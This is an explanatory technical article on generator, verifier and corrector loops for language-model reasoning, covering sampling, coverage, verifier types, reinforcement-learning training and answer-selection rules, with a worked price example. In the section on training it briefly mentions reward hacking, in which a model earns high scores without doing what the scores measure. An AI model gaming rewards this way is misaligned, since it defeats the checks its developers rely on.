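# Generator, verifier and corrector architectures for language-model reasoning

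## The three parts and the loop that joins them

A generator, verifier and corrector architecture organises language models to work on problems that take many steps of reasoning, such as a calculation, a computer program or a mathematical proof. The generator writes attempts at the problem, the verifier checks them, and the corrector rewrites the failed attempts using the errors the verifier found. The cycle repeats until an attempt passes or the system stops without a solution. Researchers have built versions of it for school arithmetic and for open questions in mathematics.

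### Sampling and reasoning paths

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes the model as a function from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary. This means that the model takes a text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The model's context is the text it receives as input at each step, including its own earlier output.

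Because the model draws each token at random, two runs on the same problem usually produce different text. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. At zero, the program should always take the most likely token, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and above zero it makes a weighted random choice. In the measurements of *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), nearly every repeat of a prompt at temperature 0.7 produced a new text. Some variation remained even at zero, where about 24% of the outputs of GPT-4o mini, an older, small OpenAI model, were distinct. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) attributes such remaining variation to the system that runs the model, not to the sampling. Even texts that differ in every sentence can contain the same ideas and make the same mistake.

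A reasoning path is one complete attempt at a problem, with its intermediate steps and its answer or proof. *STRIDE* (2026) gives a formal version. For a problem x, a path y is a sequence of steps z₁, z₂, …, z_T, and the generator G produces it with probability

G(y | x) = G(z₁ | x) × G(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × G(z_T | x, z₁, …, z_T₋₁).

Every step depends on all the steps before it, which lets a model build an argument but also makes early mistakes especially damaging. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after a wrong early decision, the later steps usually stay coherent with one another and reinforce the error.

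### The loop

Zheng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Augmented Complex Problem Solving with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, set out the architecture in its basic form. The generator writes several reasoning paths from the problem alone. The verifier judges each one. If it accepts any, the system builds its answer from those. If it accepts none, the corrector writes new paths by modifying the failed ones, and it draws on the verifier's feedback to do so. In pseudocode, with a limit on rounds that a working system needs:

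```
inputs:  problem, N (number of paths), R (limit on rounds)
output:  an accepted reasoning path, or "no solution"

paths = N independent samples from generator(problem)

for round = 1, 2, ..., R:
    for each path p in paths:
        verdict[p], feedback[p] = verifier(problem, p)
    accepted = all paths p with verdict[p] = "accept"
    if accepted is not empty:
        return best(accepted)          # exit 1: acceptance
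    if round < R:
        paths = corrector(problem, paths, feedback)

return "no solution"                   # exit 2: limit on rounds
```

A round is one pass of verification, followed by revision if the verifier rejects every path. The verifier returns a verdict, which is its decision or score on a path, and separate feedback, which is a written account of what is wrong. The function "best" stands for whatever rule picks among several accepted paths, such as choosing the one with the highest score.

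Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, warn of "over-refinement", in which a system keeps revising until the extra rounds add little or make the result worse. A limit on rounds restricts this, but the designer must still choose what the system returns when it reaches the limit. Some systems return their last attempt even if the verifier has not accepted it. Aletheia, a mathematics research agent that Google DeepMind (2026) built around a generator, a verifier and a reviser, can instead report that it failed, and the company says this made researchers' work more efficient.

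The literature has not settled on names for the parts. The table gives the common ones, along with what each part receives and returns.

| Part | Receives | Returns | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | the problem | one or more reasoning paths | reasoner, solver, policy model |
| Verifier | the problem and a path | a verdict, and often feedback | grader, critic, judge, evaluator, reward model |
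| Corrector | the problem, a failed path and usually the feedback on it | a new path | refiner, reviser |

### A small problem, worked through

A coat costs 80 euros. The shop raises the price by 25% and later cuts the new price by 20%. Suppose the generator is asked what the coat costs now and writes three paths.

- Path A: a rise of 25% and a cut of 20% make a rise of 5%. Five percent of 80 is 4, so the coat costs 84.
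- Path B: 25% of 80 is 20, so the raised price is 100. Twenty percent of 80 is 16, and 100 − 16 = 84.
- Path C: the rise adds 25 euros, which makes 105. Twenty percent of 105 is 21, and 105 − 21 = 84.

All three reach the same wrong answer, 84, through different reasoning. A system that took the most common answer would return 84 with unanimous support.

Suppose the verifier rejects all three paths. For A and C, it reports only that the final figure does not match a recalculation. For B, it identifies the error in the reduction step, which takes 20% of the original price, 80, instead of the raised price, 100. The corrector receives the problem, the three rejected paths and this feedback in its context. It keeps B's correct first step and redoes the reduction: 20% of 100 is 20, and 100 − 20 = 80. In the second round, the verifier accepts the revised path, and the loop stops with the correct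 answer, 80 euros.

The loop's result depends on the verifier's verdicts. If the verifier had accepted path B at the start, a false acceptance, the loop would have returned 84 without running the corrector. A false rejection of the revised path would have sent a correct solution to the corrector to be changed.

### Coverage and precision

In their survey, Zheng and colleagues divide the task of improving such a system into raising two quantities, coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one generated path is correct. It rises as the generator draws more paths, and training the generator and the corrector can raise it too. Precision is the probability that the verifier selects the correct path from all the generated ones, which they aim to improve by training the verifier.

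In studies of verifiers, precision more often means the share of accepted paths that are correct, and this is the meaning used from here on. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way. In an invented example, a generator writes four paths for each of 100 problems, and for 70 of the problems at least one path is right, so coverage is 70%. The verifier accepts 80 paths, of which 60 are right, so precision is 75%. If the verifier were so strict that it accepted only one path in the whole set, and that path were correct, precision would be 100%, but 99 problems would have no answer. By the survey's definition, this stricter verifier would have very low precision, because it almost never selects a correct path when there is one.

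Neither number alone shows how often the system is right. The usual measure of that is pass@1, the chance that a single output is correct, whether it comes from one attempt or from one full run of the loop. The natural comparison for the loop is best-of-N, which draws N independent paths and returns the one the verifier ranks highest, without revising it. Best-of-N fails when all N paths are wrong. More sampling may not help, because, as Cai and colleagues point out, it reduces random variation but can leave an error that all the paths share. The corrector is meant for those problems, since it starts from information the generator did not have.

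### Roles, and the models that fill them

The generator, verifier and corrector are roles. One model can fill all three using different prompts (solve this problem; find the errors in this solution; rewrite this solution to meet these objections), or a separate model can fill each. Ke and colleagues cite self-refinement as the unified case, in which one model writes, criticises and rewrites.

The idea of connecting model calls in this way is several model generations old. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treated such systems as ordinary programs, with loops and branches, in which some of the variables are text sampled from a model. The verifier's output is one of these variables, so when the verifier is a language model, its verdict is also sampled, and checking the same path twice can produce two different verdicts.

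Designs vary considerably in how they divide the roles. Liu describes Rethlas, an open-source theorem-proving system with only two agents. The generator also corrects its own proofs, and it keeps one continuous context so that partial progress and dead ends carry over between rounds. The verifier starts each round with a fresh context containing only the proof and its references, so it cannot see how the generator arrived at the proof. The system accepts a proof only if the verifier reports zero critical errors and zero gaps. The separation of generator and verifier is modeled on mathematical publishing, where authors do not referee their own papers.

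One attempt has also become harder to distinguish from a run of the loop, because recent models, trained to reason at length, often check and revise their work within a single attempt. Lu and colleagues searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Counting phrases is a crude measure, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything, but a gap of that size probably reflects a real change in how the models work.

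### Is checking easier than solving?

The case for the loop rests on the expectation that judging a solution is easier than finding one. If so, a model that rarely solves a problem outright may still recognise a correct solution among its attempts, or find the error in a wrong one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid takes many trials but checking a full grid is trivial. He also gives cases where checking is no easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. The coat problem is near the middle of this range, because the obvious way to check the answer is to solve the problem again.

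*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) offers a reason why checking might be easier than solving in reasoning problems. A solver has to discover a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, while a checker only has to test whether a given chain holds. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this a computational gap between generation and verification. They distinguish it from a factual gap (recognising a name is easier than recalling it) and an aesthetic one (recognising good prose is easier than writing it). They trace the computational gap to the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it. A proof in ordinary English that leaves steps to the reader is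 also much less straightforward to check than a Sudoku grid.

The expectation also matters for training. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward, so it needs a way to assign rewards. Wei argues that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how easily the task's solutions can be verified. During training, a reference solution, meaning a known correct one, can make checking almost effortless. A new problem has no reference solution, so the verifier has to judge without one. Using an imperfect verifier during training also makes reward hacking more likely, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure.

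The claim is a hypothesis, and researchers have begun to test it. Lu and colleagues had 37 open-weight models solve and check problems from nine benchmarks. They measured what they call verifier gain, the verifier's precision minus the solver's unaided accuracy. If a solver is right 50% of the time and 70% of the solutions the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 20 points. Gains were larger on logic puzzles, Sudoku and mathematics than on tests of common sense and specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Models gained little from checking their own solutions on any of the tasks, and more from using a verifier from a different model family. The models had up to 72 billion parameters and newer ones have since overtaken them, so the sizes of the gains are out of date. Self-checking may still be weak, however. Liu, who works with the models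 of late 2026, finds that it suppresses errors only mildly, though he reports this from experience and gives no rate.

The factual case shows that a model can recognise a right answer and still fail to reject a wrong one. Davidson and colleagues trained eight small open models on invented facts and found that the models could consistently confirm a fact before they could state it. But when the researchers then trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models tended to confirm both the old answer and the new one. A verifier that did this would be of little use in the loop, which depends on rejecting wrong paths.

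*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests a task closer to what the loop requires. People labeled each step of model-written solutions to recent, very hard competition problems, and three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, judged the steps of their own solutions. On nearly every problem, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This is encouraging, but the bar is lower than it looks. A verifier that marked every step as correct would be right about all the correct steps and wrong about all the others, so its score would equal the solving rate even though it caught no errors. Beating that rate shows that a verifier catches more errors than the number of correct steps it wrongly flags, but doesn't show how many errors it misses.

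## The generator: producing enough different attempts

The loop can succeed only if the generator produces at least one correct path, or a wrong one that the corrector can repair, like path B in the coat problem. Researchers usually measure coverage, which counts only correct paths and so understates what a generator contributes to a loop with a good corrector.

### Coverage for k attempts

Take one problem, and suppose that each attempt at it has probability p of being correct. If the generator draws k attempts independently, each fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one is correct is

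coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.2, all k = 4 attempts fail with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so coverage is 59%. Coverage rises to 89% with ten attempts and 99% with twenty.

The formula holds for a single problem. On a set of problems that differ in difficulty, using the average p overestimates coverage, because most of the correct paths fall on the easier problems, where a second correct path adds nothing to coverage. Suppose p is 0.4 for half the problems and zero for the rest, so the average is again 0.2. Four attempts cover 87% of the first half and none of the second, which is 44% of the set, while the formula gives 59% for the average p. More attempts cannot raise coverage above 50%.

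Real benchmarks behave like a milder version of this. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with k, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate over a benchmark falls much more slowly if enough of its problems have a p close to zero. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so reaching 1% takes 99 attempts. If every problem had the average p of 0.5, seven attempts would be enough.

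### Repeated sampling in practice

The study that made coverage a standard measure is now history as far as its models go. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 independent paths per problem on two sets of mathematics word problems, a set of formal proofs and a set of programming contest problems. On a fifth set, of real software bugs, they drew 250. To estimate coverage at k attempts, usually written pass@k, they drew N paths, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random k of the N would include at least one of them:

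pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then averaged this over the problems.

Coverage rose on all five sets. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software bugs in one attempt and 56% in 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from solving 0.02% of the contest problems to 7.1% over 10,000 attempts. The older Pythia models solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts, so more sampling does not help every generator. Raising coverage was also easier than choosing a correct attempt. On one of the mathematics sets, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44% between 100 and 10,000 attempts, but the methods for choosing among them gained less than a percentage point.

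Newer models on harder problems show the same rise, but it flattens earlier. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on 290 unpublished mathematics problems, 32 times each. One run solved 29% of the problems, and all 32 together solved 46%. If every problem had a p of 0.29, the formula would give almost 100%. The first doubling of attempts added 5.4 percentage points and the last added 1.5. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no run had solved, tried each 100 more times, and solved none.

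Such a ceiling applies only to a particular model. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* covers a harder set of 48 problems, of which all earlier models together had solved 13. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in one run, including 11 of those 13 and four that no earlier model had solved. By the time of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, models had together solved 20 of the problems at least once. Both models have since been overtaken. Their results suggest that many of the problems a new model solves in one attempt are ones that older models solved occasionally, and most generator training turns such occasional successes into reliable ones.

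### Training on filtered attempts

The simplest way to train a generator on its own output is to have the model write several reasoning paths for each training problem, use a program to check their final answers against the reference solutions, and train the model to reproduce the paths that pass. Developers then repeat the cycle with the improved model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises STaR, an early example from 2022, as keeping successful rationales and training on them. When the model failed a problem, STaR also showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. ReST-EM, from 2023, treated filtering and training as the two alternating steps of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method.

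The filter is needed because a model trained on all its output would learn its mistakes too. But it also skews the training set. With eight attempts per problem, a problem with p = 0.9 contributes about seven paths on average, one with p = 0.1 fewer than one, and one the model never solves none. Unless the developers limit the number of paths per problem, the model trains mostly on what it can already do. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) links lost coverage to fine-tuning on worked solutions, which makes the model more likely to write paths that closely match those in the training set.

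### Reinforcement learning on final answers

Filtered training throws the failures away, while RL uses them. In the common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, set out, the model writes a group of paths for one problem and a program gives each a reward r according to its final answer. Each path then receives an advantage, which measures how it did compared with the rest of its group:

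advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training raises the probability of the tokens in paths with a positive advantage and lowers it in paths with a negative one. Suppose two of eight paths are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct path gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one path were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes this as the main obstacle to extending what a model can solve, because it happens on the problems that most need new reasoning.

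The program that assigns the reward is usually an answer checker. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), it extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and tests whether it matches the reference, using text rules, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. It can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected format. Because it checks only the final answer, it cannot grade problems that ask for a proof.

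### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer checker also doesn't check the steps that led to an answer. In the coat problem, a path could reach the correct answer of 80 euros by using the false rule that a price rise and a later price cut always cancel out, and it would still receive the full reward. For a 25% rise followed by a 25% cut, the same rule would give 80, but the correct answer is 75.

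Ding and colleagues found that reasoning paths with correct answers often contain invalid steps. They had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, check such paths from three models, and it flagged 20 to 40% of the paths as flawed. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL on final answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct-answer paths stayed near 30%. They think flawed paths help early in training, when the model can rarely produce a sound solution, and hold it back later. Giving these paths a negative reward slowed progress at first but gave better final results on competition problems. These flaw rates rely on a model's judgement, and the rate depends on the task. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct-answer paths to school arithmetic problems themselves and found more than 90% sound.

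Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding answers still improves reasoning. They assume that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β. They prove that, in a large enough group, sound paths have a positive advantage on average and unsound ones a negative advantage, both proportional in size to α − β. But an individual flawed path that reaches the right answer still gets a positive advantage. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that where a particular mistake reliably produces correct answers, the assumption fails and training reinforces the mistake.

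Coverage figures have the same problem, since they usually count a reasoning path as correct if its final answer is correct. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) measured coverage for a small model trained on final answers, both with and without requiring correct reasoning. When correct reasoning was required, coverage was much lower and levelled off near 64 attempts.

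### Does RL narrow the range of attempts?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with the models they started from. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The starting models also solved nearly every problem that their trained versions solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more likely to find some of the solutions it could already find, but stops it from finding others.

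Wen and colleagues objected that the starting models got credit for lucky answers. They recounted with a model judging the reasoning, and the RL-trained model led at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. On Minerva it showed no improvement. The judge had only 8 billion parameters, though they ran it several times on each path. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some paths by hand. For 24 of the 25 hardest school arithmetic problems that the starting model had answered correctly, at least one path was sound. Luck therefore explains some of the crossover, but probably not all of it.

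Results from late 2026 differ on whether RL widens the range of problems a model can solve, apparently because the tasks differ. The clearest case of widening is *AuXSpec* (2026), in which a model learned to write formal specifications of what a program should do. With 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the model could solve 33 problems only after RL and one only before it. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found almost no widening in mathematics and physics. He compared 20 published RL models with their starting models, which had already learned to reason at length, using eight attempts per problem. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from being right more often on problems the starting model sometimes solved.

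In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw both effects in the same model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems and drew 1,024 attempts per test problem. On most mathematics tests, accuracy on one attempt rose but coverage fell. On BoxNet, a task the starting model rarely solved, coverage rose from 34% to 51%. Adding coding problems to the training set reversed the change on a programming benchmark.

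Coverage at N attempts depends mostly on problems whose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is around 1/N. For example, 1,024 attempts will solve a problem with p = 0.001 about 64% of the time. If training on other problems lowers p to 0.0001, that drops to 10%, and if training raises p to 0.01, success is almost certain. Neither change would be visible in single-attempt accuracy. Narrowing is therefore a matter of degree, and its effect depends on how many attempts the loop draws. With four or eight attempts, the RL-trained model is usually the better generator, but with hundreds, the rare approaches it has lost begin to matter. Nearly all this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the effect in the largest current models could be different.

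Longer RL training can also reduce coverage. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), coverage on two benchmarks rose partway through training but ended below its starting level. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) classifies most updates in ordinary training runs as overtraining if the aim is to extend what the model can solve.

### Keeping attempts different

Cheng and colleagues also counted the distinct strategies in the attempts, such as exhaustive search or an algebraic reduction. In 16 attempts per question, the average number fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it. On one coding question, the starting model used three strategies and the trained model used only one. But 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that didn't appear in the starting model's 16 attempts, though some of these strategies might have appeared in a larger sample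 from the starting model.

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy, and Brown and colleagues used no other source of variety in their experiments. It does not fully undo the effect of RL. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RL-trained model until its output was as random as the starting model's, coverage improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Drawing 32 paths per problem during training instead of eight also helped only a little.

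Varying the prompt can change the strategy directly, whereas temperature only affects how each token is chosen. The generator might be told to try induction in one attempt and to look for a counterexample in another. AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests, attached different descriptive tags to the problem for different samples. To see the possible gain using the coverage formula, suppose strategy A succeeds with probability 0.4 on half the problems and never on the rest, and strategy B does the reverse. Four attempts with A cover 44% of the set. If the model picks a strategy at random each time, p is 0.2 on every problem and coverage is 59%. Two attempts with each strategy cover 64%. Real strategies overlap much more than this, so the gain would be smaller.

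A generator can also produce different attempts by using several models or tools. When Epoch AI pooled its 32 GPT-5 runs with 95 runs of other models and set-ups, the share of FrontierMath problems solved at least once rose from 46% to 57%. Most of the models were good at the same problems, and of the 165 problems solved, 140 were solved by at least two of the six groups of runs. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that nothing else did and was the only system in the pool that could search the web.

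## The verifier as judge: scoring and selecting paths

Generating more attempts helps only if the system can pick out a correct one, and Brown and colleagues found this harder than raising coverage. The system relies on a verifier to choose, and verifiers come in three main kinds.

| Kind | Receives | Returns | Usual training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | the problem and a whole path | one score for the path | whether the final answer matches the reference |
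| Process verifier | the problem and a path split into steps | a score for each step | whether each step is correct, or how often paths succeed from there |
| Generative verifier | the problem and a path | written reasoning, then a verdict on the path or on each step | written checks that reached the right verdict, or a reward for right verdicts |

The generative kind overlaps with the other two, because a model that reasons in words can judge either the whole path or each step.

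### Scoring a whole path

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained an early outcome verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, describe the recipe. Developers sample paths for a set of training problems and give each path a label y, which is 1 if its final answer matches the reference solution and 0 if not. They then train a model to output f, its estimate of the probability that the path is correct, by minimising

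loss = −[y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)].

For a path with the right answer, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Once trained, the verifier needs no reference solution. It reads both the steps and the answer, but its training labels depend only on the answer, so a path that reaches the right answer by luck is labeled correct.

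The verifier in *HSRM* (2026) scores each path from the internal vectors that the generator computed while writing it, one for each step boundary, so it does not have to read the path again. This works only if the developer has access to the generator's internals.

### Scoring each step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, is the standard early work on process verifiers. People marked individual steps of solutions to mathematics problems, and a verifier trained on these marks chose among solutions better than an outcome verifier did. Training normally uses the steps of a path only up to the first wrong one, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong too.

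To rank whole paths, the system has to combine the step scores. Suppose a process verifier scores the four steps of path B in the coat problem 0.98, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.90, with the low score on the step that takes 20% of the wrong price. The minimum is 0.30, the product is 0.26 and the mean is 0.79. The mean is high despite the error, though Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences between these ways of combining scores in their experiments.

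Marking steps by hand is slow, so later developers have had models mark them, or have sampled several continuations from each step and recorded how many reach the right answer. Sampling measures how often a step leads to the right answer, rather than whether the step itself is correct. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of correct steps that bring the solution no closer. In a problem about a sequence of numbers defined by a simple rule, the generator listed the terms up to the twenty-first without starting on the actual question. The verifier gave these steps scores of 1.000, whereas a score based on continuations would have been low.

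Newer training methods also need fewer step labels. The verifier in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) learns from both outcome and step labels. It slightly beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM at choosing among 8 to 128 paths, although the Qwen verifier was trained on a large additional set of step labels. However, choosing good paths and finding wrong steps are separate abilities, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends testing both.

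### Reasoning before the verdict

*ScalePRM* (2025) gives the exact formats for three generative verifiers. The outcome version receives a problem, a solution and a question asking whether the answer is correct, and returns yes or no. The process version returns "correct" or "incorrect" for each step and then an overall verdict. A third version writes its reasons before judging each step. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), generative verifiers perform better on unfamiliar data than verifiers that return only a number.

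A generative verifier has no reference checks to imitate. Lee and colleagues describe the usual solution, consensus filtering, in which an existing model writes many checks and the developers keep those whose verdict matches the known label. The trained verifier's score is the probability it gives to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Because the verifier's reasoning varies from run to run, Lee and colleagues average this score over 10 or 16 checks of the same path.

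The other option is to train the verifier with RL. *AgentV-RL* (2026) gives a verifier a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, its 4-billion-parameter verifier picked a correct path for 73.8% of problems when choosing among 32 paths and 79.0% when choosing among 128. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older general model used as a judge, fell from 53.0% to 51.0% with the same increase in paths. The models differ in more than their training, but the drop shows that extra paths may not help a weak judge. The reward does not depend on the verifier's written reasons, so it does not train the verifier to give useful feedback.

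A capable general model can serve as a verifier without further training. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate attempts at computer tasks from 1 to 20. A standard judge reports only its most likely rating, which left 27% of comparisons between attempts tied. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged all the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an attempt with a 60% chance of a 16 and a 40% chance of a 12 averages 14.4, while one with a 60% chance of a 16 and a 40% chance of a 19 averages 17.2. A standard judge would give both a 16. Averaging raised the share of pairs in which the correct attempt scored higher from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating the evaluation 16 times and splitting it into three criteria each improved accuracy by about three points.

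### Which kind judges best?

Lee and colleagues trained outcome and process verifiers, each in a number-only and a generative version, and compared them under the same conditions. In mathematics, process verifiers beat outcome verifiers, as Lightman and colleagues also found, and generative versions beat number-only ones. But on a test covering 14 subjects, including law and health, number-only outcome and process verifiers were about equal, generative process verifiers did poorly, and generative outcome verifiers were the most reliable.

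They give two explanations. The first is that errors accumulate along a path. If a verifier wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, a sound path of 10 steps has an 82% chance of passing, but one of 50 steps has only a 36% chance. A verifier that stops at the first mistake also rejects paths that later correct it, as long paths often do. The second explanation is noise in the 14-subject training data, because a model marked the steps. The verifiers had at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger models might mark and judge steps well enough to change the ranking. But errors accumulate whatever the model's size, so a step verifier for long proofs needs a very low error rate on each step.

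### Three rules for choosing an answer

Let y₁, …, y_N be the paths, A(yᵢ) the final answer of path i and V(yᵢ) its score. The common selection rules are:

- **Best-of-N:** return the answer of the path with the highest V(yᵢ).
- **Majority vote:** return the answer a with the largest number of paths for which A(yᵢ) = a.
- **Weighted vote:** return the answer a with the largest sum of V(yᵢ) over the paths for which A(yᵢ) = a.

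Majority voting is also known as self-consistency, and needs no verifier. In the coat problem, suppose the generator writes these five paths:

| Path | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 84 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.85 |

Path 5 works out the raised price correctly and then stops. It could still score highly because none of its steps is false. Best-of-N returns its answer, 100. The majority vote is tied between 84 and 80, and a program that breaks ties in favour of the earlier answer returns 84. In the weighted vote, 84 gets 0.55, 80 gets 1.30 and 100 gets 0.85, so it returns 80, the correct answer. (For all three rules to disagree without a tie, there must be at least six paths.) The weighted vote can also return a wrong answer. If the verifier had scored paths 3 and 4 at 0.40 each, their total of 0.80 would have lost to path 5's 0.85.

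*Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced the weighted vote and compared it with the other rules, using 100 paths per question. The models are long obsolete, but the results are still informative. On school arithmetic with the strongest generator, code-davinci-002, the majority vote got 80.0% of questions right, the verifier alone 65.9% and the weighted vote 82.3%. With the weakest, davinci, the figures were 21.3%, 27.0% and 30.6%. The weighted vote did best with both generators, while the verifier alone beat the majority vote only with the weaker one.

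Voting requires answers that a program can match, so it cannot choose between proofs. A generative verifier can compare proofs or other long solutions directly. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) used RL to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to choose from a set of candidates, and the model consistently beat majority voting in mathematics and programming. Kwok and colleagues run a tournament that compares paths in pairs. Comparing all pairs among 20 paths would take 190 comparisons. Their tournament takes 74 with three leaders, because it first compares each path with two neighbours and then compares every path only with the leaders.

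A verifier can also outperform majority voting by solving the problem itself, without being good at selection. On a test of family relationships, Li and colleagues' verifier raised accuracy from 43.8% to 95.9%, perhaps because training on that task had taught it to work out the relationships. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examines this possibility for questions about videos, using controls that separate a verifier's ability to choose among candidates from its ability to answer the question. The weakest of five verifiers gained the most from seeing the candidates, and weak verifiers tended to favour answers in certain positions on the list. Some gains did come from selection, including one of 7.94 points over majority voting when the verifier and generator were different models.

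The size of the gain also depends on how easy the answers are to check. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a verifier choosing among 32 paths cut the error rate from majority voting's 24.7% to 3.1% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. These rates cover only problems with both correct and wrong paths. But a few lines of code can check a Countdown solution, so the result is weak evidence of how much a verifier would help on problems whose answers are harder to check.

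### Guiding the generator step by step

All these rules choose among finished paths. Fadeeva and colleagues brought the verifier in earlier, while the generator was still writing. Their method, verifier-guided self-consistency, works as follows:

1. The generator proposes the next step of a path.
2. A process verifier estimates V, the probability that the step is correct. A second model estimates Q, the probability that the path will reach the right answer if it continues from there.
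3. The program accepts the step with probability w = (V × Q)^α, where α controls how much the scores matter.
4. If the program rejects the step, the generator proposes another. After five rejections, the program picks one of the five at random, with chances proportional to w / (1 − w).
5. When five paths are complete, the program takes a majority vote on their answers.

The method aims to draw paths with probability proportional to G(y | x) × V(y | x)^α, where G is the generator's own probability for the path and V(y | x) is the product of its step scores. If α is 1 and the verifier's probabilities are accurate, this is exactly the distribution of the generator's correct paths. A step with V = 0.9 and Q = 0.7 has a 63% chance of acceptance at α = 1 and a 10% chance at α = 5. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that the procedure matches the target except when all five proposals for a step fail and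 one is picked at random. That exception is common, and accounted for about two thirds of steps at α = 10.

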